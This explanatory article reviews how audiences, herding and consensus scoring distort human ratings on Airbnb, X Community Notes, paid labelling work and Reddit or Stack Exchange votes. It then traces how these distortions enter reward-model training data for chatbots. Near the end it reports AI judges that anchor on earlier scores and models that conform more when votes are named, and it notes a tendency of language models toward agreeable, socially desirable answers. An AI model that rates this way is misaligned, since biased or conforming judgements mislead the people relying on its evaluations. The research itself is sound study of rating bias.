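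The effect on the ratings was small. Five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73% of guests' ratings, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. One-star ratings from guests also became 31% rarer. After Airbnb introduced the new system for everyone that July, three- and four-star ratings became more common. Seeing the host's review first seems to have pushed ratings towards both ends of the scale, because some guests rewarded a good review and a few retaliated against a bad one.

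Fradkin and colleagues note in the 2015 draft that hiding reviews lowered the share of top ratings by 7.7 percentage points in an earlier laboratory experiment, compared with about 1.5 points in their own early results from Airbnb.

The experiment measures only part of the effect of visibility, because hiding reviews for a few days removed only the chance to retaliate in a review. Guests in both groups still knew that their host and future guests would eventually read what they wrote, with their name on it, so they kept every other reason to be kind.

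### Kindness to people the rater has met

Some of those other reasons show up in guests' answers when Airbnb asked them separately whether they would recommend the place. The 2015 draft calls these answers anonymous, but they were private in the sense used here, because Airbnb never published them but could match them to each guest's public rating. Of the guests who would not recommend their host, 6% still gave five stars. Such contradictions continued when reviews were hidden.

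These contradictions were also more common when the guest had rented a room in someone's home than when they had rented the whole place. Fradkin and colleagues compared stays with hosts who sometimes let a room and sometimes the entire home, and found that guests who rented the room were more likely to give four or five stars to a listing they wouldn't recommend. The contradictions became less frequent when a casual host grew into a business with several listings. Guests seem to find it harder to criticise a host they have talked with in person.

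Most of Airbnb's good ratings were probably sincere. In private, 97% of reviewers said they would recommend the place, so there were few bad experiences to hide. High ratings alone are poor evidence that raters are being kind, and a developer whose chatbot gets 90% thumbs-up can't tell from that number whether users are pleased or just polite.

### More honest reviews, but no better matches

Researchers found no evidence that hiding reviews on Airbnb helped travellers avoid bad listings, though franker reviews should make this easier. Fradkin and colleagues report no reduction in adverse selection, where poor hosts or guests stay in the market because others can't identify them. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin writes that they failed to detect an effect on market outcomes even with large samples. Perhaps a change of one percentage point in five-star ratings was too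 small for anyone to act on.

A similar reform on eBay seems to have done more. When eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, its ratings became more informative and buyers became more satisfied, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite. Retaliation may have been a bigger problem on eBay, where, before the change, sellers answered more than 20% of buyers' negative reviews with negative reviews of their own, as Fradkin and colleagues note.

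Another Airbnb experiment suggests that harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Airbnb offered some guests who hadn't written a review a $25 coupon to write one. Holtz and Fradkin report that the offer raised the number of reviews by 70% and lowered the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points. The coupon brought in disappointed guests who would otherwise have kept quiet. But later guests at those listings had slightly worse matches, by the measures Fradkin describes, apparently because the paid-for reviews were less closely related to quality than the voluntary ones.

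### When the rated party is a computer

A chatbot doesn't lose income when it gets a thumbs-down. If users think of it as a product, the marketplace results suggest that they should rate it fairly candidly. Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation where a rating harms nobody in particular, and note that ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out than ratings of people. One study they cite found that Amazon reviews became more negative over time.

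People may also be polite to machines out of habit. Nass, Moon and Carney tested this in 1999, in *Are People Polite to Computers?* Participants did a task with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings, and their answers varied less. A second experiment, with computers that spoke, had the same result. The computer had no feelings to hurt, so the participants seem to have followed the ordinary rule against criticising someone to their face.

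Both experiments were small, and the effect may not have lasted. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated an early experiment from the same line of research and found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way. She suggested that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new.

The failed replication leaves the question open for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation. If the 1999 result did carry over, users would rate a chatbot more kindly when it asked in the chat whether its answer had helped than when the same question appeared on a separate form. This politeness would mostly affect thumbs and star ratings, because raising every answer's rating by the same amount doesn't change which of two answers a user prefers.

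## Do raters change their answers when they are scored, or told they are training an AI?

People who know their choices will train an AI change them, at least in a simple bargaining game. In experiments published since 2023, they turned down unfair offers of money more often than other players, and kept doing so days later. The evidence about scoring is weaker. After X began to score raters on whether they agreed with the final outcome, those with minority views moved towards the majority, but a lot else changed at X that autumn.

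Paid raters of AI outputs usually face both pressures, since they know they are training a model and someone checks their work.

### How companies check paid raters

A company that buys thousands of comparisons can't reread them all, so it looks for signs that a rater is careless. It may mix in questions it already knows the answers to, or use consensus scoring, which means giving the same comparison to several raters and seeing who disagrees with the rest. Raters who do badly can lose their pay for the work or their access to more of it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, a client can reject work without paying for it, and many clients only accept workers whose past work was nearly all approved.

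*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025. It reports that raters are usually chosen by past accuracy, speed and how rarely they disagree with others.

Checking raters with questions that have known answers works well for facts. If a rater is comparing two answers about the capital of Australia and suspects a check, she has a good reason to look it up. But if she is comparing two business assessments, the "known" answer is just somebody's opinion. She can't tell which questions are checks, so she may answer every question the way she thinks the client would.

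### When a coin toss scores better than honesty

Suppose a paid rater compares the two assessments of the furniture company's second shop and prefers the blunt one. Two other people will rate the same pair, and she thinks each of them has a 70% chance of picking the flattering one. The client pays 10 cents, but only if her choice matches the majority of the three. She needs at least one of the other two to agree with her, so her chances are

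$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{blunt}) = 1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$$

$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{flattering}) = 1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$$

An honest answer earns the rater 5.1 cents on average, and a dishonest one earns 9.1 cents. She will pick the flattering answer unless giving her real opinion is worth at least 4 cents to her. Herding requires her to see someone's earlier rating, but here a guess is enough.

A rater who chose by coin toss on comparisons like this one would match the majority 71% of the time. By the client's measure, he would be more reliable than a careful rater who honestly disagrees with the majority.

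The rule puts pressure on raters who have reason to think they are outnumbered. Raters who prefer the flattering answer already earn the most by saying so. A rater with no idea what the others think may also do best by being honest, since her own taste is some evidence of theirs. If all the outnumbered raters switch their answers, a 70–30 split becomes a unanimous vote, and the client will probably take the agreement as a sign of good data.

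Raters can also be wrong about what other raters prefer. If 60 out of 100 preferred the blunt answer but everyone expected the others to prefer the flattering one, all 100 might pick the flattering one, and the scoring would reward them all for agreeing.

### Guessing what the client wants

Munir and colleagues report this kind of guessing in paid labelling, especially among workers in poorer countries. They write that the threat of non-payment pushes workers to hide their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants", and that pay schemes encourage quick, generic answers. This fits the payoff example, but the review groups findings by theme and doesn't measure how many labels change for this reason.

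It describes a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury of raters altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. This gives some idea of how much disagreement scoring could remove. Those raters disagreed because they saw the comments differently, so a scoring rule that pushed them to agree would have removed real information.

The review also reports that volunteers often label specialised data more accurately than paid workers. Munir and colleagues attribute this to motivation, but volunteers may also know more about the subject. Some projects have monitored workers' faces or brainwaves while they label. Munir and colleagues argue that this damages the data further, but monitored workers might also pay more attention. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters to judge the same comparisons with or without monitoring, and with or without a penalty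 for disagreeing.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

X's fact-checking programme, Community Notes, provides real ratings from before and after X introduced consensus scoring. Volunteers write short notes on posts that may mislead people, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes the ratings, and Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them in *Auditing the Auditors* to study the effects of the scoring.

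X doesn't simply count votes. It turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits them to the formula

$$\text{rating} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $h_u$ is how generous the rater usually is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's slant, $g_n$, and is positive when the two are on the same side.

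Suppose the baseline is 0.2, the rater's generosity is 0.1, and the note has a general helpfulness of 0.4 and a slant of 0.6. A rater with a viewpoint of 0.5 should give it 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.0. An equally generous rater on the other side, at −0.5, should give it 0.4. The formula attributes the gap to their politics, not to the note. X shows a note to the public if its general helpfulness, $i_n$, is at least 0.4, so a note that only one side likes tends to stay hidden.

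In September 2022 X added a score called Rating Impact, which goes up when a volunteer's rating matches the note's final status and down when it doesn't. New volunteers need a minimum score before they can write notes, and writers can lose that right if X's system labels at least three of their last five notes as not helpful. None of this affects anyone's pay, but people who join a fact-checking programme presumably want to write fact-checks.

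### What changed after September 2022

X doesn't publish the viewpoint scores, so Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed them week by week by running X's code on the ratings. They treated 1 October 2022 as the start of the new rule.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the majority side | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the centre | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Link between viewpoint and rating, same 1,202 users | 0.792 | 0.525 |
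| Posts on controversial topics whose first note ended up as helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note ended up as helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The third row is the correlation between $f_u g_n$ and the rating a person gave. It would be 1 if people always rated notes higher the better the notes matched their viewpoint, and 0 if viewpoint made no difference. The correlation fell among people who rated both before and after the change, so new volunteers with different habits can't directly explain the drop.

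Minority raters also seem to have avoided controversial notes. The share of their ratings that went to these notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Agreement is easier to predict on uncontroversial notes, so raters trying to protect their scores would have a reason to rate more of them.

Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that raters were conforming strategically. They back this up with a model in which a rater chooses her report, $a$, to maximise

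$$-\frac{\rho}{2}(a - r)^2 - \frac{1-\rho}{2}(a - m)^2,$$

where $r$ is her real opinion, $m$ is the outcome she expects, and $\rho$ is the weight she puts on honesty. Her best report is $\rho r + (1-\rho)m$. If she thinks a note deserves 1 but expects it to end up at 0, she reports 0.8 when $\rho$ is 0.8 and only 0.4 when $\rho$ is 0.4. The model assumes that $\rho$ is lower for more controversial notes.

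In this model, the platform misjudges how helpful some notes are. It also undercounts the minority, because its estimate of each rater's viewpoint mixes her real position with the expected consensus. Suppose the mix is 80% her own position and 20% a consensus at +0.5. A rater at −0.5 then appears at −0.3, still in the minority. A rater at −0.1 appears at +0.02, so the platform counts her in the majority.

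### What else changed that autumn

X introduced the rule for everyone at once, so the study has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of YouTube's dislikes. Other events around that time also make the comparison harder to interpret. A news report cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues says that X made the notes visible to all its American users in October 2022. Elon Musk bought the company at the end of that month, and the midterm elections followed in November. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, which helps explain why the share of helpful notes rose on all topics. The relaxed definition may have helped uncontroversial notes more, since raters on both sides are more likely to agree on them.

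Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to separate changes in behaviour from changes in who was rating. Among volunteers who had joined before October, the share on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% over the following months. Among those who joined between October and January, it stayed at about 50%. Because the new volunteers were more evenly split, their arrival alone wouldn't have made the majority look bigger.

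But the new volunteers were under the same rule and needed a good score before they could write anything, so they had at least as much reason to conform. Yet half of them were on the minority side. The comparison also starts in October, after the rule took effect, so it doesn't show how either group behaved without the rule. With a later version of X's code, the fall among the older volunteers was 3 points instead of 6.6.

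The viewpoint scores are also relative. The code compares each rater with everyone else, so a long-standing volunteer's score can change because other people joined, even if she rates as she did before.

The weaker correlation between viewpoint and rating could be good news. X wants people to judge whether a note is helpful, not whose side it is on, and the correlation would also fall if the score taught them to do that. We can't tell from the ratings whether someone rated an opposing note highly because she had come to see its merits or because she expected it to win.

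The prediction errors don't clearly support conformity either. Ratings became harder to predict, but if raters were all aiming at the same outcome, their ratings might have become easier to predict, unless they were bad at guessing that outcome. The arrival of many new people and new subjects could have made ratings harder to predict even if no one was rating strategically.

The results by topic depend on a rough sorting of the notes. The main method left 64% of notes without a topic, and the study's three methods agreed on only 11% of the notes that all three could sort. The study gives fairly good evidence that rating patterns changed after September 2022, but much weaker evidence that the scoring caused the change.

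### Rewarding steady raters instead of agreeable ones

Alimohammadi and colleagues also propose a different way to decide which raters to trust. It gives more weight to people whose ratings are predictable, even if they often disagree with the majority.

The platform first fits the formula as before and computes each person's residuals, which are the differences between her actual ratings and the ones the formula predicts. It then averages the squares of her residuals to get her variance, $\sigma_u^2$, and fits the formula again, weighting each of her ratings by $1/\sigma_u^2$.

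Suppose one rater is usually 0.1 away from her predicted rating and another is usually 0.5 away. Their variances are 0.01 and 0.25, so their weights are 100 and 4, and the first rater counts 25 times as much. She could keep this influence even if she nearly always dislikes the notes that most people like. As long as her viewpoint explains those dislikes, the formula predicts them and her residuals stay small.

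Alimohammadi and colleagues tested this on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. The median error in predicting the next week's ratings fell by 28%, but the average error fell by only 6%, so the method seems to help a lot with ordinary ratings and much less with the ones the formula gets badly wrong. The test measures how well the method predicts ratings, not how well it identifies helpful notes.

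The method removes the penalty for predictable disagreement, but it doesn't reward honesty. Someone who always guessed the outcome correctly and reported that guess would also have small residuals and a high weight. A rater who usually agreed with her side, but spotted a factual error that nobody else had noticed, would have a large residual on the rating that mattered most. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights are the best choice of this kind when everyone reports honestly, but they leave open whether the weights would make people more honest.

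For AI feedback, this would mean scoring a rater on whether her choices fit the pattern of her past ones. To learn that pattern, a developer would need many ratings from each person and a formula that describes differences in taste as accurately as this one describes political differences.

### Giving up money to train an AI

The experiments on AI training provide stronger evidence about cause because the researchers randomly chose which participants would train an AI. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject very unequal ones.

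In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. About half the participants were told that their choices would train an AI that they would play against in a later session. They saw on-screen reminders with a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". They rejected unfair offers ($3 or less) more often than the control group did, but the groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more.

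These participants could have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. To check, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 335 people and added a group whose AI would play only against other participants. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to face their own AI, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. Both also rejected more of the fair offers than the control group did, apparently those of $4. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes similar results from another version in which no participant would ever face the AI.

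In both published experiments, participants treated the AI's offers much like another person's. They saw each partner only as a simple icon, so this is weak evidence about whether people would be polite to a chatbot that talks to them.

Participants gave up very little money. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if the round with that offer was chosen and nothing otherwise, or about 0.6 cents on average. A paid rater who could lose her job for an unusual answer has far more at stake, and might not take that risk to improve a model.

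*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments, with roughly 200 to 300 people in each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected unfair offers more often when they thought they were training an AI. They came back for a second session two or three days later, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything, but those who had trained an AI before still rejected unfair offers more often.

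Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, although people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier behavior. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, a developer couldn't get their everyday preferences just by telling them the next batch won't be used for training.

### Teaching the AI or impressing an observer?

People can change their answers to teach an AI even if they don't care whether anyone sees those answers. The furniture company's employee might enjoy the flattering assessment but pick the blunt one when she is alone, because she wants the chatbot to warn her colleagues about bad plans. Treiman does something similar on social media. She told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in an article republished by Government Technology, that she swipes quickly past some videos so the algorithm will show her fewer of them.

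People sometimes teach AI systems to behave badly. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist statements, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

The two motives need different remedies. Hiding the employee's name from her colleagues removes her reason to impress them, but she can still try to teach the chatbot. Telling her less about how the company will use her answer might weaken her motive to teach the chatbot while leaving her reason to impress her colleagues.

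The 2023 experiments couldn't separate the motives, because only the people training an AI saw a picture of a webcam, which may have made them feel watched. The effect remained after the researchers removed the picture, according to Government Technology, so the picture wasn't the whole cause. But the words "used to train AI" could also make people feel that someone will look at their answers.

Teaching doesn't fully explain the results either. People didn't care who was going to meet the AI and didn't stop once the training was over, which one wouldn't expect if they mainly wanted to teach it. According to WashU's account, the researchers hadn't asked people about their motives, and Kool thought they might just have been "taking the easy way out" by following their natural dislike of unfair offers.

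*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by changing the AI's role. Participants now trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make later. Anyone who planned to make offers to that AI had a selfish reason to teach it to accept unfair ones, and accepting them also paid more immediately. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. The rejections are evidence against a plan to make money, but participants who wanted to teach the AI to refuse unfair offers, or to look fair to the researchers, would also have rejected them.

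A cleaner test would vary two messages separately, telling some people that their answers will train an AI and some that a named person will read them. The size of each effect would show how much people change their answers to teach the AI and how much they change them because they have an audience. The test would not settle whether the fairer answers are better for an AI to learn from.

### Most people don't read the details

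Ordinary users may be less affected than the participants in these experiments, who saw a reminder with every offer. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) gave some participants a choice closer to the one on a real website. These participants could agree to let their answers train an AI, and could read more about how it would work. Most agreed, but most didn't read the details.

People who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who did read rejected more unfair offers. A second experiment found that long explanations had about the same effect as short ones.

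Reading the notice may not have caused the difference, because people chose whether to read it. Those who want to find out how an AI will use their answers may care more about fairness to begin with. Either way, the data mix two groups who behave differently, and a developer can't separate them without recording who read the notice.

If this carries over to chatbots, most people who click thumbs-down in a private chat are probably just reacting to the answer, while a few are trying to teach the model. Paid raters train the model as their job, so they may resemble the people who read the details, and many of them also have a score to protect.

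## Which data used to train AI models was given in view of others?

The clearest case is forum votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people could see how earlier users had voted. Developers have turned millions of those votes into training pairs. Paid raters usually can't see one another's choices, but the company that pays them can. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied who could see people's ratings of AI outputs, so nobody knows how large the distortion in any of these datasets is.

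The table shows the usual arrangement for each source. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. In a voting arena, people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models wrote them. The last column is an inference from the evidence on surveys, platforms and marketplaces.

| Source | Who can see who gave the rating | Does the rater see earlier ratings? | Who has power over the rater | Plausible distortion |
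|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | Reddit, but not other users | Yes, as a running score | Nobody in particular | Herding |
| Stack Exchange votes | The site, but not other users | Yes, as a running score | Nobody in particular | Herding |
| Accepted answers on Stack Exchange | Everyone | Yes | Nobody, though the asker may want more help | Herding, kindness to the person who answered |
| OpenAssistant ratings | The project, possibly other volunteers | Unclear | The organisers, slightly | Conformity, if volunteers saw one another's ratings |
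| Likes on shared images | Often the person who posted | Usually | Sometimes a friend or client | Herding, kindness |
| Arena votes | The arena's operators | No | Nobody in particular | Little from visibility |
| Thumbs buttons in chatbots | The developer, and sometimes an employer | Usually not | The employer, on a work account | Caution at work |
| Reactions in group chats | Everyone in the chat | Yes | Colleagues and managers | Social desirability bias, herding, kindness |
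| Paid comparisons | The company that pays, or its contractor | Usually not | Whoever checks the work | Guessing the expected answer |

The leading AI companies don't publish the full mix of preference data used to train their current models, so it is unclear how much each source contributes to a chatbot released in 2026.

### How Reddit votes become preference pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Stanford lists training reward models among the dataset's purposes, in a description last updated in March 2023.

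Comparing scores alone would favour whoever posted first. Suppose two equally good answers to a question each gain ten points an hour, but one is posted at noon and the other at three. By six, the first has 60 points and the second has 30, and someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that readers much preferred the first.

SHP deals with this by using a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. The two raspberry answers would therefore drop out. If the three o'clock answer had reached 80 points by six, despite its late start, the pair would go in and the later answer would count as preferred. (One of the numbered rules in Stanford's description gives the order the other way round, but the introduction and the data field for the time gap both have the preferred comment coming later.)

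Not every developer has controlled for the timing of comments. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments for Anthropic, treating the comment with more upvotes as the better one. They describe filtering out bots, deleted comments and weaker forums, but mention no rule about timing.

### What the timing rule leaves in

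The rule removes the advantage of posting early, but an answer can still benefit from a lucky first vote. Suppose the later of two equally good answers happens to get an upvote in its first minute. Reddit moves it up the page, more people read it, and some of them follow the first vote, so it may finish ahead only because of that vote. It is hard to say how often this happens. A single random upvote raised final scores by 25% on another news site, but had no significant average effect on Reddit comments.

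The rule may increase the share of pairs decided by this kind of luck. If readers like two comments equally, the earlier one will normally have the higher score, and SHP ignores the pair. SHP includes the pair only if something else has given the later comment a higher score, and it then records a preference that readers don't have. SHP also includes pairs in which the later comment really is much better, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

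Stanford's description of SHP warns that Reddit's scores are public and influence voters, so users voting independently might not have produced the same preferences. It adds that a model trained on SHP may not work as well where people vote without seeing the score.

SHP also leaves out comments with a score below 2, so a comment that sank after an early downvote may never appear. Stanford suggests training only on pairs with a large score gap, such as those where one comment has at least twice the other's score. A large gap would be good evidence of a strong preference if people voted independently, but herding also widens gaps.

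Stanford expects the language model FLAN-T5-XL to pick the preferred comment in 72–73% of SHP's test pairs after training on the whole dataset. But those pairs come from the same kind of public voting as the training data, so the test measures how well the model predicts Reddit scores, not what people would choose alone.

Social desirability bias is probably a smaller problem with Reddit votes, because Reddit shows the score but not who voted. A user who upvotes an unpopular opinion has little to fear from other users.

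### Stack Exchange and its accepted answers

Askell and colleagues also made 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They gave each answer a score,

$$\text{score} = \text{round}(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})) + \text{accepted},$$

where "accepted" is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative vote total got a score of −1. They then paired answers whose scores differed.

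This formula offers some protection against herding once an answer has several votes. Five upvotes and ten upvotes both give a score of 3, so a popular answer that doubled its votes through herding might gain nothing. The first vote has much more influence, because it raises an answer's score from 0 to 1 and can therefore decide which of two little-read answers counts as better.

Accepting an answer is also more public than voting, because everyone, including the answer's author, can see which answer the asker accepted. An asker may accept an answer partly out of gratitude to a stranger who spent an evening fixing their code, much as a client may give a freelancer a fifth star. In the formula, acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its upvotes.

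Askell and colleagues trained first on these pairs, then on a smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. Other developers can use similar data. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* contains more than 10 million examples, with at most ten pairs per question. Its description includes no timing rule. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds Stack Exchange votes to those from Reddit. Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, markets more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators" for training language models.

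### Volunteers, arena voters and paid raters

OpenAssistant's contributors produced 161,000 messages in 35 languages and 461,000 quality ratings, according to GitHub's *awesome llm human preference datasets*. As volunteers, they didn't risk losing pay, but they may still have cared what others in the project thought of them. Any effect on their ratings would depend on whether they could see one another's, which the published totals don't show.

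Arena voters have less reason to misreport their preferences. In Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a user asks a question and votes on two newly generated answers, so there are no earlier votes on that pair to follow. The user also doesn't know which company's model wrote each answer until after voting.

But "blind" means only that the voter can't see the models' names. Others may still be able to see her vote. *LLM-Feedback*, a collection of datasets, includes 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from April to June 2023. Each record has the full conversation, the vote, the time and an anonymised user ID, but a voter could still be recognisable from what she typed. This probably distorts few votes, since most people are unlikely to think about it while voting.

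Paid raters are in a different position because somebody checks their work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A worker who has to imagine being the user may struggle to separate her own preference from the one she thinks the client expects.

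Some pressure towards agreement comes before rating begins, when raters are selected. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that for GPT-3, OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%). This kind of selection may exclude dissenters, whereas consensus scoring gives them a reason to change their answers. Both would make the data look more consistent.

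### Thumbs, likes and reactions

The same thumbs-down button can collect private ratings on personal accounts and visible ones on work accounts, if an administrator can see who clicked, as with Copilot. A developer who combined these ratings would need to record the type of account to tell which were private.

ChatGPT also sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which she prefers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presumes that OpenAI uses these choices to train later reward models. The user sees no tally of other people's choices, so her choice is less open to herding than a forum vote.

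Likes on shared images are like forum votes, except that they often show who gave them. On Instagram, for example, the person who posted a picture can see who liked it. An image model trained on these likes would learn partly which pictures people enjoyed, but also which ones had an early lead and which artists had loyal friends. Asking each user to privately pick one of several generated pictures would avoid the last two influences.

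Reactions in group chats are the most visible feedback in the table, since a colleague can see both the earlier reactions and who left them. They may also be among the least used for training, since Salesforce's advice for Slack is about improving an app's prompts. A company that did train a model on the furniture firm's team channel would be training it on the kind of choice that the employee reversed in front of her colleagues.

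### Has anyone tested visibility directly?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on how people give preferences, but apparently none varied whether others could see the feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, for example, a set of experiments from 2025, varied the training that raters received and the wording of the question. Its participants also compared paths, not answers from a chatbot.

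In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked why they had. They didn't object in 91% of those cases, and some praised details of the answer they had just rejected. If people's preferences are this weak, an audience might easily change them. But some participants seem to have noticed the swap and kept quiet, and Wu didn't vary who could see their choices.

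Comparing existing datasets can't replace an experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta had an AI model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

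The datasets differed more when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets also had different raters, questions, AI models and instructions, any of which could explain this gap, so it may not be due to who was watching.

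The nearest direct evidence on whether such ratings are valid comes from work that Ghafouri and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material differently. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. So choosing which raters to count as reliable can change what a model learns to refuse.

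This doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right. Someone who gives nearly every request 100 will look consistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

The study also didn't test the effect of visibility, since it didn't compare ratings that others could see with ratings they couldn't. A consistency check might miss an audience effect completely. If the furniture company's employee picked the flattering answer every time her colleagues were watching, her record in the team channel would be perfectly consistent. The check could reveal the effect only if it also included choices she had made alone.

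### Do AI judges follow earlier scores?

Many AI models shift their scores toward an earlier score they are shown, at least when that score is low. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information.

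The average fall in those seven models ranged from 0.03 to 0.71 points and was largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In closer tests of selected models, it made little difference how low the earlier score was, so the models may have been responding to being told that the text had failed before rather than moving towards a particular number. A warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the effect in the case the researchers tested. All eight models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

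AI judges don't always move towards what others think. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) showed judges the answers that other participants had supposedly given to a factual question, but no scores. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B rated the same answer higher when those participants were right and lower when they were wrong. GPT-4o and three other judges did the reverse.

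Some models also vote differently when told their votes will be public. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. Four of them sided with the other voters more often when the prompt said the ballot was named rather than anonymous. This looks like a human audience effect, although the task was very different from judging an answer.

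Hiding the scores wouldn't necessarily make AI judges independent, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges.

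## What does the distortion do to a model trained on the data?

An audience does the most harm to a trained model when it makes raters favour one kind of answer. The reward model then scores that kind of answer too highly, and further training can turn a modest shift in the ratings into a large change in what the chatbot writes. If an audience makes raters equally generous to both answers, comparisons between them aren't affected, but star ratings and thumbs-up counts rise. Herding, in which raters follow the ratings they can already see, makes a large set of ratings much less informative than its size suggests.

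All this follows from the arithmetic of the standard method, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in a real chatbot. Language models tend to give socially desirable answers, but they could have learned to do so without visible feedback.

### Adding an audience to the formula

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater's choice depends only on how much the two answers are worth to her. An audience term adds the people watching:

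$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big((u_A - u_B) + w(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

As before, $u$ is what an answer is worth to the rater. $s$ is how much her audience would approve of the answer, and $w$ is how much she cares about their approval. If she thinks nobody will see her choice, $w$ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose the furniture company's staff compare a blunt answer (A) with a flattering one (B), and the blunt one is worth slightly more to them, with $u_A - u_B = 0.4$. In private, about 60% choose the blunt answer. In the team channel, the flattering answer looks one point more acceptable, so $s_A - s_B = -1$, and the staff give this difference a weight of $w = 0.6$. The audience term is then −0.6, the total falls from 0.4 to −0.2, and 45% choose the blunt answer.

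In a firm that prides itself on being hard-headed, the audience term might be +0.6 instead. The blunt answer would get 73% of the votes, so the two answers would be ranked correctly, but the gap between them would look two and a half times its true size.

Most audiences in the survey research shifted answers by less than ten percentage points, so a 15-point fall represents a strong audience effect. An audience term of −0.2 would lower the share by five points, to 55%.

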